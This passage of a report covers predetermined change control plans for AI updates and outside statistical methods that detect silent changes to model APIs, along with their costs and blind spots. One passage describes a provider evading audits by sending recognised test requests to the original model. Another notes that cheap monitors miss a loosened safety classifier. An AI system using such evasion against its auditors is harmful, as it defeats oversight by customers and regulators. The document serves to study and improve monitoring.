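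According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals. Each retrained version would have to find at least 92% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans, raise no more false alarms than before, and do no worse on older patients. The manufacturer could not use the plan to release a version that failed any of these tests. The plan also would not cover using the program on children or to look for tumors. Those changes would fall under the ordinary rules and might need a new application.

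Other countries may adopt similar plans. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalized a document on how regulators can do so (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

Parts of this would suit a general assistant. Heron's company could decide in advance that it may reword the prompt's formatting rules, move the default effort level between medium and high, and replace a classifier with one that performs at least as well on a set of attacks. The plan would list the tests and the passing score for each change. Removing a classifier, adding a payment tool or introducing newly trained weights would fall outside the plan and require a larger assessment.

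The stroke program does only one task, though, and doctors can establish whether each scan shows a stroke. People use an assistant for new kinds of work every week, and many of their requests have no agreed correct answer, so a plan for an assistant can't define "no worse" as clearly. Advance approval also depends on the quality of the tests, and such a plan might have allowed the word limit that made Claude Code worse, which looked like a harmless formatting edit and passed its first tests.

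The medical system also has a regulator that can reject a weak plan. A company that writes a plan for its own chatbot can choose easy tests, unless it publishes the plan or an outside body reviews it. Publishing the plan would also let customers check whether the company followed it.

The FDA has not settled how to treat generative AI even in medicine. In August, the FDA (2026) asked how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One idea under discussion is to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach in principle. It would also help with assistants, since the same prompt edit deserves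 more testing in a version of Heron that pays bills than in one that drafts emails for a person to check.

### How outsiders detect silent changes

All these triggers work best for the company that makes the change. Customers, researchers and regulators usually have only the API, so they have to infer a change from the answers it returns.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, drew wide attention to changes in behavior between versions of the same model. They asked the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4's March snapshot usually gave. The June snapshot mostly gave only an answer, and it labeled almost 99% of the numbers composite. Since half the numbers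 were composite, that alone produces a score near 50%. The drop is therefore clearer evidence of a large change in behavior than of a loss of mathematical ability.

The study also introduced a "mismatch" measure, the share of questions on which two versions' final answers differ. It resembles the drift statistic in *RADE* but compares the content of the answers. On another arithmetic task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed. However, OpenAI offered the two snapshots as separate versions, so the study did not uncover a silent change.

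*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for detecting whether an API serves an altered model. The tester collects answers from the API and from a reference, such as a published model run on the tester's own computers, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character, and compares whether answers within each set match more often than answers from different sets. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, it detected a median of 77.4% of altered models at a 5% false-alarm rate. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

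In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that serve a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a completely different model would have. A closed model has no published weights to compare with, but a tester can use the API's earlier answers instead. *You've Changed* (2025) describes another test of this kind and suggests that developers share the work through community-run observatories.

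One such audit costs less than a dollar, but running one every hour becomes expensive. Later methods cost less because they need very little text from the model. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely first tokens of its answer. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages. It can detect a single additional step of training. However, only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return these probabilities.

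Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect changes to a model from its output tokens alone. At temperature zero, a model nearly always gives the same first token, so small changes don't show. But on some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the output varies randomly between them. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. If the ties are even and the answers independent, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving three identical answers to one such prompt. The method therefore uses five prompts with three answers each, which lowers the chance that all five prompts do so to about 0.1%. The team found tied prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints.

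*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stability Monitor that uses longer samples. It sends 800 short requests, converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them with a baseline. It accumulates evidence over successive checks because repeated testing otherwise produces many false alarms. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year on a model that never changed.

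| Method | What it uses for one check | Performance in controlled tests | Cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | About 250 answers | AUC 0.67 | $146 a year |
| Log probability tracking | First-token probabilities from 10 one-letter requests | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
| Tied prompts | 15 first tokens | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year |
| Stability Monitor | 800 short answers | Caught four of five kinds of change at the next check; a small temperature change took 18 | Not given |

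AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The first two rows come from the log probability study, which used many very small changes, and this partly explains why model equality testing does so much worse there than in its own paper. The third row comes from a similar but not identical set of models and changes.

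On real services, the log probability team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The tied-prompt team followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. Checking an endpoint hourly with its method would cost $0.52 a year. One of the 8 changes matched an entry in the changelog of Together AI, which had redirected an old Mistral model's name to a different model. For most of the others, nobody outside the companies knows what happened. When the log probability team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

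### Why an alarm does not identify the cause

An outsider sees only the outputs. In terms of P(y | x, w, c), the monitors can show that the probability of y has changed for some input x, but not whether the cause was new weights w, a new configuration c, different chips or a busier server. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, but the outputs alone could not have revealed the cause. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier.

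Some services vary so much that it is unclear what counts as a change. In November 2025, nearly every check of one Kimi model on the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model was perfectly stable on its developer's own service. Leshin and colleagues note that server load can alter a model's outputs, which makes it hard to tell a deliberate update from constant instability.

The pattern occasionally hints at the cause. On one endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the system converts tokens to text. Researchers are also building tests for narrower questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) concerns relays, which pass requests on to another company's model, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) concerns the effort setting. A narrow test can confirm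 or rule out an explanation only if someone has already thought of it.

The cheapest monitors are also poor at detecting the changes that matter most for safety. If Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, a monitor that sends only the letter "x" would get the same reply as before, because that request never comes near the classifier's threshold. An outsider would have to send borderline biology questions and count the refusals. A monitor that reacts to one extra step of training, on the other hand, will flag changes that no user would notice. Monitoring an API also reveals little about a chat app with its own prompt. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

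*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also evade the tests by recognizing unusual audit requests and sending only those to the original model. Ordinary product decisions can hinder testing too. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which makes single-token checks there more expensive.

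An outside alarm is therefore best used as a behavior trigger. A customer who receives an alarm can rerun the tests in its own contract and ask the provider what changed. The provider can find the cause by comparing two manifests, if it is something the manifests list. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who test these services in good faith, so that providers could not use their terms of service to stop them.
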